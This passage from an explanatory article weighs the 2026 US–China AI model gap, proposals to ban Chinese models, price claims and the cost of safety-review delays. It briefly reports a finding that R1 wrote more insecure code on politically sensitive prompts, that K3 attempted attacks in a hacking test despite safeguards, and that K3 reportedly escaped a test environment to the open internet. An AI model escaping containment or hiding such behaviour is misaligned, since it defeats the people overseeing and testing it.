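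Politicians drew new conclusions from the smaller gap. President Trump threatened to block American access to Chinese models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned of sanctions over alleged intellectual property theft. Beijing called this "technological bullying". Huang kept to his position of the year before, telling Axios that excellent open-source models "should be used".

A small gap is a weak argument for banning Chinese models, because it means American customers would lose more useful models. The better arguments for restrictions don't depend on the gap. The Just Security article, for example, cites the security company CrowdStrike's finding that R1 became up to 50% more likely to write seriously insecure code when a prompt touched on subjects that are politically sensitive in China. The article opposes an immediate ban, partly because nobody can recall weights already downloaded.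 It proposes public tests first, then standards, then restrictions on models that fail, and estimates that a robust testing programme would cost $60 million a year.

The price gap was also easy to exaggerate. Alvin Graylin, a technology specialist, told DW that for 98% of customers a 1% to 2% difference in knowledge wasn't worth paying ten to 20 times more. That price difference may be accurate for the cheapest Chinese models, but K3 was only 40% cheaper than Opus 4.8.

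Chris McGuire cited the joint British and American hacking test of K3 as evidence of an American lead. Khanna later cited the same test in his letter to Lutnick because K3's safeguards hadn't stopped it from attempting attacks. He also mentioned reports that the model had since escaped a test environment and reached the open internet. The two readings are compatible because McGuire was asking who was ahead, while Khanna was concerned about what the model might do.

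### Whether American companies could afford to wait

Slowing down became a practical question in June 2026, when US government restrictions kept Fable 5 off the market for 19 days while officials debated the safety and national security risks of releasing it. GLM-5.2 came out during those 19 days.

A 19-day delay is between 7% and 11% of the American lead if the lead is six to nine months, as Sacks said. scaling01 counted 37 days from Fable 5's release to K3's, and by that measure the same delay is about half the lead. The disagreement over the length of the lead therefore matters to anyone deciding how long a safety review can last.

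But the restriction delayed customers' access, and it may not have delayed Anthropic's research at all. A company can keep training its next model while the government examines the last one, and its staff can keep using the model the public can't. The comparison with China's lag applies more directly to a halt in training, which would delay the development of new models.

Waiting can also do harm unrelated to competition between companies. A security researcher told Axios that he used the frontier American models to learn what attackers would soon be able to do. If the government kept those models from people like him while Chinese models improved, defenders would have less warning. The harm depends on how soon a dangerous ability becomes freely available, so the lag in hacking ability is the one that matters to him. On Britain's tests, that lag was four to seven months for the best open-weight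 models that summer.
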